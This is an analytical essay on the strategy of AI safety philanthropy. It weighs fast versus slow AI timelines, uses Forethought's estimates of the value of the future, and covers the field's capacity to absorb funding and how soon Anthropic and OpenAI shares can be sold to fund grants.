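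A foundation that waits gives up the growth that early grants could have started. When the forum republished Ord's essay in January 2026, one reader thought the movement should have spent more on growth over the previous decade, because it still had too few talented people and too little power for problems of this size. If that is right, and progress is fast, there will be more money than the available people can use.

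### The case for slow worlds

Slow progress gives donors time to train researchers, found organisations and start large projects, some of which need years before they produce anything. Outreach to school and university students is nearly useless for a transition in 2027 but could matter a great deal for one in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of helping a candidate win a junior political office that may lead to a senior one, or of developing a community of AI safety researchers in China. All these examples come from Forethought.

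More time also helps funders choose better projects. Some of the threats that Forethought worries about, including AI-assisted coups, have received in-depth analysis only in the past few years. Another decade or two could reveal much better ways to reduce these threats, and progress in mathematics, philosophy and institutional design could also help.

Governments would also have longer to respond if progress were slow. Slow progress might include a long period in which AI systems could do useful research but were still under human control. Donors could then pay for research by those systems and scale it up much faster than a human workforce.

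Most of these advantages, however, help everyone. If governments understand the problem and fund the work, takeover risk falls and an extra dollar from a private donor achieves less. A slow world can therefore be much safer and still offer donors poor value. Slow progress may also reduce donors' influence. Many people in AI safety work at the leading AI companies or know people who do. Those connections would be less useful if a government ran the leading project, and even less useful if that project were in China.

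Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh neglectedness (how few others are working on a problem) against tractability (how much extra work would help). If AI progress is slow, safety is less neglected but perhaps more tractable, and we can't determine which effect is larger by listing considerations.

### Forethought's split between two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, the end of 2035 and the end of 2045.

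In the 2027 scenario, a leading US company develops advanced AI first, in a world much like today's. Software improvements then drive very rapid progress. Donors are rich from their investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money effectively in time. In the 2035 scenario, the US probably still leads, though China has a real chance of leading and other companies may have overtaken the current leaders. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, AI has been part of ordinary life for years, and the transition is probably slower.

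They then separate two ways of helping. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The other, which they call trajectory impact, is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup or improving public reasoning. Write *P* for the probability of avoiding takeover and *v* for the value of the future if humans avoid it. The scale runs from 0, the value of a future after AI takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *v*, and for small changes:

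gain = (change in *P*) × *v* + *P* × (change in *v*)

The first term, the gain from reducing takeover risk, depends on *v*, which most comparisons of fast and slow worlds leave out. Cotton-Barratt's models, for instance, treat averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever it happens. But preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a dictator then uses AI to rule the world.

The second term depends on *P*, which Taylor and MacAskill expect to be higher if the transition comes later. They couldn't say whether the improvements available to a donor would be larger or smaller in slow worlds, so they based their conclusion on the higher chance of survival. For work on improving the future, they tentatively recommend planning for 2045, and their summary gives transitions more than ten years away as the best target. To use invented numbers, if humans avoid takeover 50% of the time in the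 fast world and 90% in the slow one, the same improvement in *v* is worth 1.8 times as much in the slow world.

### What a future without takeover is worth

For work on takeover risk, Forethought had to estimate *v* itself. Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, which requires four things. No group of fewer than 20 people can end up controlling nearly all resources, and no other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, can derail civilisation. Enough people with good enough values must hold power, and they must avoid major mistakes in working out what they value and in bargaining with people who value other things.

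Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. The last row is the product of the other four, recalculated from the published inputs.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
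| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, *v* | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

According to Forethought, the 2035 future is worth 30–50% more than the 2027 one and 55–90% more than the 2045 one. The 90% figure is too high because Taylor's published total for 2045 is 0.14, but her inputs multiply to 0.157. With that correction and less rounding, the 2035 future is worth 75% more than the 2045 one by Taylor's estimates and 62% more by MacAskill's. It is worth 31% more than the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates and 56% more by MacAskill's.

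According to the paper, the main problem with 2027 is extreme concentration of power, and with 2045 it is the influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. Taylor, for example, considers the chance that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all the others. She thinks that in 2027 this country is almost certainly the US, where a 22% risk of a coup accounts for 19 of the 24 percentage points of risk. By 2045, she thinks China is as likely as not to gain such a lead. If it does, she gives extreme concentration of power a 50% chance, which contributes about 25 of the 27 points.

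But these two dangers roughly cancel in the first row, where the three dates differ by only a few points. Most of the gap between the totals comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Concentrated power matters there too, because rule by a hundred people would pass the first test but leave few chances for one of them to have good values. However, Taylor and MacAskill don't derive the figures in these two rows from anything more specific, and Taylor calls hers "illegible guesses".

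If those two rows had the same figures for every date, the 2035 future would be worth only 4–6% more than the 2027 one and 8–10% more than the 2045 one. Smaller changes would put 2027 first. Taylor would have to raise her 2027 figures for values and reflection by eight percentage points each, and MacAskill would have to raise his by 3.5 points for values and ten for reflection. Taylor's assumption about China has less effect. If she halved the chance of extreme concentration under a dominant China, the 2035 future would still be worth about two-thirds more than the 2045 one.

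The estimates are the judgements of two people, who began by expecting later transitions to lead to better futures and changed their minds partly because of China. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem because they worked on the model together.

Taylor's estimates of *v* are also about four times as high as MacAskill's. This gap affects whether a funder should work on takeover risk at all, but not which date is best for reducing it, since that depends only on the ratios of *v* between dates. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of avoiding takeover in 2035. Cutting takeover risk by ten percentage points is then worth as much as raising *v* by about 0.01 on MacAskill's estimate, or about 0.04 on Taylor's. Someone who shares MacAskill's pessimism therefore has more reason to work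 on raising *v*, which does more good when the transition comes late.

### Why workers and funders get different answers

Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.6 points in 2027. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy staff can reduce the risk by that much more in 2027 than in 2035. They already know the field and can start immediately, so they should focus on 2027.

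Taylor and MacAskill think an early transition would limit funders differently, because the field would be short of talented people and few projects could absorb tens of billions of dollars. By 2035, donors would have had time to expand gradually and could perhaps pay for large amounts of research by AI systems. The note therefore advises funders working on takeover risk to focus on a transition closer to 2035.

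The advice for funders depends much more on how well money can be spent than on the value of the future. The estimates of *v* reduce the value of a dollar in 2027 by a factor of at most 1.6, and the greater neglect of safety research in 2027 could easily outweigh that. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. According to the forum version, committed money grew by 24% a year, excluding funds from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. If total safety research grows by 10–25% a year, it will be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. With logarithmic returns, a unit of research would reduce takeover risk 2.1 to 6 times as much in 2027 as in 2035. Allowing for the better future in 2035 lowers this ratio to between 1.4 and 4.6.

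With logarithmic returns, a dollar does more good in 2035 than in 2027 only if it buys much less useful research in 2027. It would have to buy less than 73% as much if the advantage is 1.4, and less than 22% as much if it is 4.6. That could well be true if donors are competing for few researchers, but Forethought doesn't estimate the difference. On the S-shaped curve, a dollar could do more good in 2035 even if it bought the same amount of research in both years. In the earlier example, a unit of research did about three times as much good in the middle world as in the fast one.

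The note also expects shares in today's leading AI companies to be most valuable if the transition comes early, because over a longer period a slump might cut their price or new companies might overtake them. If both claims are right, a foundation holding these shares would gain the most from them when it has the most trouble using extra money. This counts against holding the shares when an early transition is compared with one in 2035. The comparison with 2045 is less clear, because both authors think the 2027 future is worth at least as much as the 2045 one, and the field may be crowded by 2045.

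### Newer estimates

*Timelines to what?*, from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier, is much more favourable to fast worlds. It weights work that matters before 2029 three times as heavily as work that matters between 2029 and 2036, and work that matters later a third as heavily. A unit of work would therefore do nine times as much good in the earliest period as in the last.

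The author combined these multipliers with an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. Greenblatt put 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Applying the multipliers changes these shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

The change is enough to reverse a career decision. Suppose a two-year master's degree would make someone 40% more effective from 2029 until 2036 but keep them from working before then. By Greenblatt's shares, starting work immediately scores 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 45, or 63. With the multipliers, starting immediately scores 87 and the degree about 60. A multiplier of just 1.2 on the years before 2029 would make the two options equal, so the reversal doesn't require one close to 3.

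The estimate is weak evidence about money, though. The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the author says they may be totally wrong. The example also concerns someone who can start work immediately, and Forethought also favours early dates in that case. Delaney, who had read Forethought's note, held a milder version of the same view. He thought the reasons for acting on fast worlds were somewhat stronger and suggested planning around the 30th percentile of a person's forecast.

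One of Delaney's reasons is that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, because if progress turns out to be slow, there is still time to make a new plan. This is a good argument for starting urgent projects first, but a weak one for buying AI shares, because a foundation with diversified holdings can start the same projects.

### A late transition is not always a slow one

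So far, the case for slow worlds has combined two kinds of time. A *late* transition gives people more years to prepare before AI takes over AI research, while a *gradual* one gives them more time to respond after that begins. A transition could be early but gradual, or late but abrupt.

Forethought expects later transitions to be more gradual, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. The faster of these processes will probably be automated first, so a later transition is more likely to depend on slow ones such as building factories. Second, if improvements in AI are harder to find than people expect, progress will be slower both before and after the transition starts.

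OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) also says that a gradual transition is easier to make safe. But it reports that many OpenAI staff considered an early, gradual transition the safest combination. They thought an early start would make a gradual transition more likely, not less, because less spare computing power would have built up. If chips accumulate for years while researchers lack some crucial idea, the first system to use that idea could improve very quickly. OpenAI has an obvious interest in believing that an early start is safe, but the mechanism is plausible.

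Both can be right, because the effect of a delay depends on its cause. If AI is late because every step is difficult, the transition will probably be gradual. If AI is late because of one missing idea, or because a government restricted training but let companies keep buying chips, the transition could be abrupt.

An example with invented numbers shows why an investor should care. Suppose the field completes 1 unit of research before an early transition and 20 before a late one, and a gradual transition allows 4 more. Each dollar donated is fully converted into useful research, except in an early, abrupt transition, where only 25 cents of it becomes research in time. The last two columns show how much each dollar achieves on the two earlier curves.

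| Transition | Research completed | Value per dollar, diminishing returns | Value per dollar, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, abrupt | 1 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Early, gradual | 5 | 0.044 | 0.064 |
| Late, abrupt | 20 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Late, gradual | 24 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

If early transitions are abrupt and late ones gradual, as Forethought expects, *k* is 2.4 on the diminishing-returns curve and 0.5 on the S-shaped curve. A funder who thinks returns follow the S-shaped curve should then hold fewer AI shares. If early transitions are gradual and late ones abrupt, *k* is 4 on both curves, and the same funder should hold more AI shares.

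This matters even if the funder isn't confident in OpenAI's view. If late transitions are always gradual, a 10% chance that an early one is gradual would bring *k* up to about 1 on the S-shaped curve, because a dollar does 13 times as much good in an early, gradual transition as in an early, abrupt one. The assumption that only 25 cents of each dollar becomes research matters about as much. If donors could use 54 cents of each dollar in an early, abrupt transition, *k* would reach 1 even if early transitions were never gradual.

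## Estimating how much the field can spend well in a short time

In the last example, how a funder divides its money could depend on whether 25 cents or 54 cents of each dollar becomes useful research before an early, abrupt transition. The true figure depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much money it can spend in a given time before extra money does much less good. Even if a grant is approved in days, training someone to lead a research team can take years.

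### What the field spends now

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168M to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351M in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1B in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352M in August 2026 alone.

The table draws on the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of 13 funders. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, publishes the list and updated it on 1 November.

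| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | For 2025, public grants from its AI fund and a wider catastrophic-risk fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Money it directs for donors; the 2026 figure is a target it has since taken off its website |
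| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for 2026 that includes other causes, such as animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | A target; it had raised over $60M by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its main grant round, mostly for AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mostly small grants and academic research |

The rows add up to about $570M in 2025 and $1.85B in 2026. These totals count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own. The 2026 total includes $650M from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, most of which is a target or a guess. Without those four, the total is $1.2B.

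AI safety funding from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest to count. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba said the foundation was finalising more than $130M in grants for "AI resilience", which covers engineered pandemics and cyberattacks as well as the behaviour of AI models. The foundation had not published a list of recipients by 1 November, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to AI safety in the narrower sense.

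The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is easier to check. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes 86% of the fund's 2025 grants to AI. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute $20–40M across all its rounds, but it recommended $63M in its main round alone after a second donor joined.

Government budgets are smaller and steadier. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) £66M for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60M a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. When AISI announced the first 60 grants, it put the project's total at £27M, but some of that money comes from companies and foundations, so adding the full amount to their own totals would count their contributions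 twice.

AI companies employ many safety researchers but rarely publish what they spend on them. Their outside donations are easier to see, such as Nvidia's promise to give UK researchers computing that it values at $250M over five years. Counting any of this requires deciding what qualifies as safety work. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* noted in 2023 that companies, universities, governments and traditional foundations all fund things with some relevance to AI.

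A $1B commitment may also pay for work spread over several years. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70M over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68M over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The totals therefore show how much funders can approve in a year, which may be well above what grantees can use in that time.

### Grantmakers, founders, managers and researchers

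Grantmakers judge proposals and look for new ones. Luke Muehlhauser (May 2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30M in the first year, and plausibly more than $100M. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. By one rough estimate, about 50 people worldwide work full-time as AI safety grantmakers. They could handle $1.5B a year at $30M each, or $5B at $100M each.

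This limit can ease fairly quickly. Muehlhauser said several people his team hired during or straight after university moved large sums within 18 months. But experienced staff have to manage new hires, which limits how many can join at once, and 18 months would be most of the time available if only two years were left.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10M. He also pointed out that the fund hires temporary evaluators who have been in the community for a while but may not have six years of AI safety experience. They move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He argued that the fund should stop doing this if it doesn't work, and that otherwise Coefficient could hire evaluators the same way.

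Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want funders other than Coefficient, or its next project may be useful but below Coefficient's bar. It may have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its application. More grantmaking staff would help only with the last two. A project below the bar is a sign that good uses for money are running out, even if staff have plenty of time to evaluate it.

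Marcus Abramovitch, who leads a grant fund on Manifund, had a different objection. He guessed that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety, or 28 for every grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the number of people who *could* work in the field with funding was more relevant, and that creating an organisation takes far more time than renewing a grant. This reply gives a good reason to hire people who can find founders, but less reason to hire people to review applications.

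Founders may be scarcer than ideas. Muehlhauser had dozens of project ideas that needed founders, including new auditors of AI companies. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders $200,000–$2M to start and more if they succeed. A funder can estimate how much new organisations could spend in their first year by multiplying the number of credible founders by what each could spend. Fifty founders with $2M each would use only $100M, a tenth of what nonprofits already spend. Most of the benefit would come years later, when some of those organisations had become large.

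A shortage of managers limits how fast existing organisations can grow. BlueDot says it went from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year, but a group of 300 can't grow at that rate as easily. Suppose nonprofits spend $1B a year now and can grow by 50% a year without getting much worse. They could spend $2.25B a year after two years, and would need just over five years to reach $8B. At 25% growth, they could spend $1.6B a year after two years, and would need more than nine years to reach $8B. Coefficient gives the same reason for expanding early, saying that money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

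To estimate how much the number of researchers limits spending, a funder can start with the training programmes. MATS, one of the largest, began with a cohort of five and now runs several cohorts of about 100 a year. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If it trained 300 people a year, 240 stayed in the field and each cost $500,000 including computing, the field would have room to spend another $120M a year. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so it could perhaps grow faster with more mentors, if enough of the applicants it rejects are good.

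Abramovitch's headcount of 1,400 people provides a rough check. $1B is about $700,000 for each of them, and many work for companies or governments and don't need grants. So either the field is much bigger than he thought, or a lot of the money goes to computing and other costs that can grow faster than staff. If it's the second, donors could more easily spend a lot well in a short time if AI progress is fast.

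### What if every doubling halves the value of a dollar?

Early in 2026, Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluates grants for the pooled fund Lightcone Commons, estimated how far these limits reduce the value of extra money. He put AI safety nonprofits' spending at about $1B a year. He thought good opportunities remained but were several times worse than the average grant, because the best ones already had funding. Doubling the rate of giving, he estimated, would probably cut the value of a further dollar by about another half.

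Suppose the average dollar of the current $1B does one unit of good, and "several times worse" means four times worse. One more dollar then does 0.25 units. If each doubling of annual spending halves the good an extra dollar does, an extra dollar does 0.25/*F* units when the field spends *F* billion dollars a year. Adding up the value of every dollar between $1B and *F* billion gives 0.25 × ln *F* billion units of extra good.

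| Yearly spending | Good done by one more dollar | Total good (billions of units) | Average good per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1B | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $2B | 0.13 | 1.17 | 0.59 |
| $4B | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| $8B | 0.03 | 1.52 | 0.19 |

Spending eight times as much would do only about 50% more good. The extra $7 billion would achieve as much as $520 million does at today's average return. This again assumes logarithmic returns, but to yearly spending instead of all the research ever done, so each doubling adds about 17% of the good that today's spending does. If "several" means three, the gain from the eightfold increase is 69%, and if it means five, 42%.

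Suppose donors have $16B to spend before the transition. If they have two years, they must spend $8B a year, and the last dollar does 0.03 units of good. If they have eight years, they can spend $2B a year, and the last dollar does 0.13 units. The last dollar in the fast world does a quarter as much good as in the slow world, which matches the 25 cents in the earlier example.

However, applying that ratio to the research curves would count part of the effect twice. Stein-Perlman attributes the decline both to later money going to weaker people and organisations and to earlier recipients having already taken the most important problems. The curves already account for the second reason. If each reason alone would halve the value of a dollar, a dollar in the fast world buys half as much research, not a quarter. In the earlier comparison of an early, abrupt transition with a late, gradual one,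 this raises *k* from 0.5 to about 0.9 on the S-shaped curve, which would nearly eliminate the case against AI shares.

The figures for $4B and $8B are very uncertain because Stein-Perlman guessed the effect of one doubling, and the table applies that guess to two more. If each doubling cut the value of a dollar by a third, spending $8B would do 83% more good than spending $1B. If each cut it by two-thirds, spending $8B would do 30% more good. The speed of the increase also matters, because a field that doubles over five years can train new managers, while one that doubles in a few months will mostly bid up the pay of the managers it has. Research by AI systems could also change how quickly returns diminish, since it may not require a proportional increase in human staff.

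His starting point may already be out of date. He expected giving to reach about $2B a year by the time Anthropic's staff could sell their shares, and Manifund's total for 2026 is already close to that. If those commitments turn into spending next year, his estimate implies that one more dollar will do about half as much good as it did when he wrote. Coefficient says it keeps finding opportunities it is excited about, but each new grant could still be much worse than the last.

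### Ways to spend faster

Funders can make larger grants. Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20M in 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160M, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Large grants save grantmakers' time and let an organisation hire for several years ahead, but they depend heavily on a single judgement about one team.

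Funders can also decide faster. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved $10M towards a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, but by November it had given only about $9M across 1,276 grants. Fast small grants may therefore help find new people without absorbing much money.

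Another option is to let more people make grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000–$500,000 each to grant outside its main rounds. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes a platform where volunteers review proposals in public, and those with good records could later manage money. The platform's first round gave a total of $1M to 33 of 581 applications. A reader asked Muehlhauser why funders didn't just investigate less. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, replied that the field already investigates less thoroughly than it did a year ago.

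Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful, so funders don't have to predict which projects will succeed. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had paid $75,000 this way by September. Prizes also pay after the work succeeds, but the funder sets the goal in advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5–20M to whoever gets leading AI companies to inspect one another's security.

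Both methods save grantmakers' time, but researchers still need an income until the payment arrives. Unless someone lends or invests the money first, the work will go to people who can afford to wait for payment. A short deadline makes this worse, because a team that still has to be formed may not finish in time to win anything.

### How haste goes wrong

Funders in a hurry tend to copy one another, because another donor's approval is quicker to check than a project's merits. They favour polished proposals from familiar people and rarely have time to check how earlier grants turned out. The best founders may also spend more and more of their time talking to donors.

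The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected one track of its 2026 round to distribute $2–4M, but the track ended up with $31M. The chief executive of the company that runs the process reported confusion and delays, and said that some applications that evaluators recommended went unfunded. The sudden growth may not have been the main cause of these problems, but it probably made the process harder to run.

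The FTX Future Fund was the field's most famous attempt at fast giving. Funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, it opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100M that year. By the end of June, its own update reported 262 grants and investments, roughly two a day, worth about $132M in total. These were spread across several causes, including AI safety. To move quickly, the fund held an open call for applications and gave outside experts their own grantmaking budgets.

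FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. People who had hired staff or left jobs because of those promises had to find other donors quickly. Some who had already received money worried they would have to return it. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, later agreed to pay back about $27M. Longterm Wiki, summarising a survey from mid-2023, says the collapse left a significant gap in funding.

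Fast grantmaking didn't cause the bankruptcy, and the fund closed too soon to show whether its quick decisions were good. Grantees were hurt because they depended on a single source of wealth that vanished. Even an honest foundation could repeat that mistake if it kept its endowment in AI shares, promised three years of grants, and the shares then lost most of their value. It can avoid this by paying grants up front or holding the promised money in safer assets. Concentrated funding is still a problem for the field, since Coefficient accounts for more than half of the giving Manifund expects in 2026.

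### Signs that money is still short

Many organisations have not seen a large increase in funding. In one online discussion in 2026, a participant who had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global health and wellbeing projects said that none had mentioned new donors. Several were looking for other sources of income or expected to lay off staff if their next grant application failed. Another participant described funding for nuclear security as dire. These fields share some donors with AI safety, so the reports are a reason to doubt that there is a general funding boom, but they provide little evidence about how much AI safety groups could spend well.

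The July edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin (2026)* observed that nearly all of AI safety's big funders, other than the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for years. The public's growing interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Abramovitch has argued that organisations can't prepare for large sums before receiving them, because they need money to start hiring. If he is right, some of the field's apparent shortage of capacity is due to a lack of reliable funding.

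The same organisations also keep being recommended for funding. In late 2024, Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* listed METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, among groups that could use more money. Alexander's list of five in May 2026 included both. Another reader noted that Coefficient had funded most of the five within the previous year, though perhaps not on the scale Alexander had in mind. So well-known organisations probably still had room for tens of millions of dollars. That matters a lot to a small donor, but the five extra grants Alexander proposed total only $50M, or 5% of a year's spending.

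Some neglected fields may also have room for more funding. Stein-Perlman thought that human intelligence amplification, which aims to make people smarter through biology or technology, could easily use $100M and probably much more if grantmakers worked at it. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2–4M for a 2026 round on human self-enhancement and empowerment. But some of the main approaches would take decades, because children born through genetic selection would have to grow up before they could do research. Funding opportunities like these therefore raise the value of money mainly if AI progress is slow.

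### How to tell when capacity is the limit

A funder can start by recording why it turns down or delays each proposal: the project fell below its funding bar, nobody had time to assess it, or nobody suitable would lead it. If most were good but waiting for review, the funder needs more grantmakers. If most fell below the bar, extra money is already worth much less than the average grant suggests, and faster approvals won't help.

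Grantees' financial accounts also help with this estimate. If grants to a group of organisations double in a year but their headcount and use of computing grow by only a fifth, most of the extra money must have gone into reserves or higher prices, including higher pay. Higher pay can be worth it if it attracts people from outside the field, and Coefficient encourages grantees to compete for talent in this way. The field gains much less when one safety nonprofit uses higher pay to hire from another.

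The most direct method is to ask evaluators what they would fund with a bigger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports such an exercise by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its evaluators had already specified how quickly the value of extra money would fall at each organisation, so the fund could simulate adding $5M or $15M to a round of about $35M. The extra money would have gone to more than 50 recipients. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would have received $780,000 of the first $5M but only $950,000 of the full $15M, while METR's share would have grown from $220,000 to $1.2M. By the evaluators' judgements, SecureBio was close to the limit of what it could spend well and METR was not, although the fund used a slightly different rule to divide the last $10M.

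Even the larger simulation raised one fund's budget by only 43%. A foundation choosing its investments would need to ask evaluators about budgets two, four and eight times the field's current spending. It should ask each evaluator twice, once assuming grantees have two years to use the money and once assuming they have ten. The foundation can then use the ratio between the last dollar's values under the two assumptions in its portfolio calculation, as long as the evaluators judge only how much research the money buys, since the curve accounts for the value of that research.

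## Checking whether the money arrives in time

Even if the field could use more money, several things have to happen before a gain on AI shares helps anyone. Investors have to notice the progress and bid up the shares, and the foundation has to sell them and make grants. Grantees then have to hire people, who need time to produce something useful. A two-year delay matters little if AI progress is slow, but it could take up all the remaining time if progress is fast.

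The usable share is the fraction of an investment's payoff that a funder can sell, grant and turn into work before it is too late to matter. If a foundation's stock grows to $300M but only $150M pays for work in time, the usable share is 50%.

### Where the time goes

The table gives rough durations for three kinds of holding. The ranges for hiring and results are guesses. The range for grants runs from Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval to the typical one-year delay when nobody is free to assess proposals.

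| Step | Shares bought on a stock exchange | Anthropic shares held since before its listing | OpenAI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price reflects AI progress | Years before the transition, or not until it is under way | The same | Usually at the next funding round |
| The holder can sell | Days | Up to 12 months from November 2026 | 6–24 months, if OpenAI lists in 2027 |
| The funder makes grants | 2 weeks to 12 months | The same | The same |
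| Grantees hire people | 1–12 months | The same | The same |
| The work produces results | 6–24 months | The same | The same |
| Total after the price moves | 8 months to 4 years | 8 months to 5 years | 14 months to 6 years |

Most of the wait usually comes after the sale, so even a foundation that can sell its shares tomorrow may need years to get results. The totals assume that each step starts when the last one ends, but a well-prepared funder can start some steps earlier.

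### Who can sell, and when

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had been trading on the Nasdaq for less than two weeks and OpenAI was still private.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US financial regulator. It filed publicly in late October. US rules require at least 15 days between the public filing and the start of marketing to investors, according to IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* Anthropic set a price of $83 a share on 18 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. Going public took nearly six months from the first filing, and most existing holders had to wait longer to sell their shares.

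They had to wait because of lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell shares for a fixed period after a listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the schedule from the prospectus. The seven founders can't sell most of their shares for up to 365 days, although they can transfer up to 29% after about 180 days. Some investors who own more than 0.5% of the company also face limits for up to 365 days, but they can sell part of their holdings earlier.

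Staff can sell sooner. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling.

The schedule lists the maximum number of shares holders can sell from each date. Those maximums add up to about 10% of the shares in the first 76 days, just over half by mid-May 2027 and all of them by mid-November. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* gives a slower start, with about 22% of locked shares free by early May.

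Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some will then put them in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity while the donor decides where to send it. These funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), so the money may take even longer to reach a working charity.

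Lab equity is slow to sell mainly for people who got it early. A foundation that buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq today faces none of these delays. At the closing price on 23 November, $100M would buy about 1.1 million shares, roughly 0.1% of the number sold in the listing, and the foundation could sell them the same week.

Even shareholders who are free to sell may get a poor price, because many others can start selling on the same date. Michael Kramer, a market strategist quoted by Financial Express, pointed to the chip company Cerebras, which listed in May. Its shares stayed near the listing price for a while, then fell at the end of September as insiders' shares came onto the market.

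OpenAI is further behind. It said on 8 June that it had submitted a confidential IPO filing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, later said he expected it to be ready to list in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) adds that OpenAI was raising about $30 billion privately, partly in case the listing slips. If it lists in mid-2027 with lock-ups like Anthropic's, its largest holders may not be able to sell all their shares until mid-2028.

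Until then, OpenAI's shareholders depend on private sales. The most orderly kind is a tender offer, in which the company or investors it has approved offer to buy existing holders' shares at a set price. The company usually decides who may sell, how much and when, so a foundation can't count on a tender offer when it needs cash.

Buying private shares through a middleman is riskier. Before its listing, Anthropic said it did not allow special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to pool investors' money for one purchase, to buy its stock. Many claimed to own some anyway, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Axios doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce the ban, but a foundation that holds a stake through one of these vehicles may still have trouble proving what it owns when it tries to sell.

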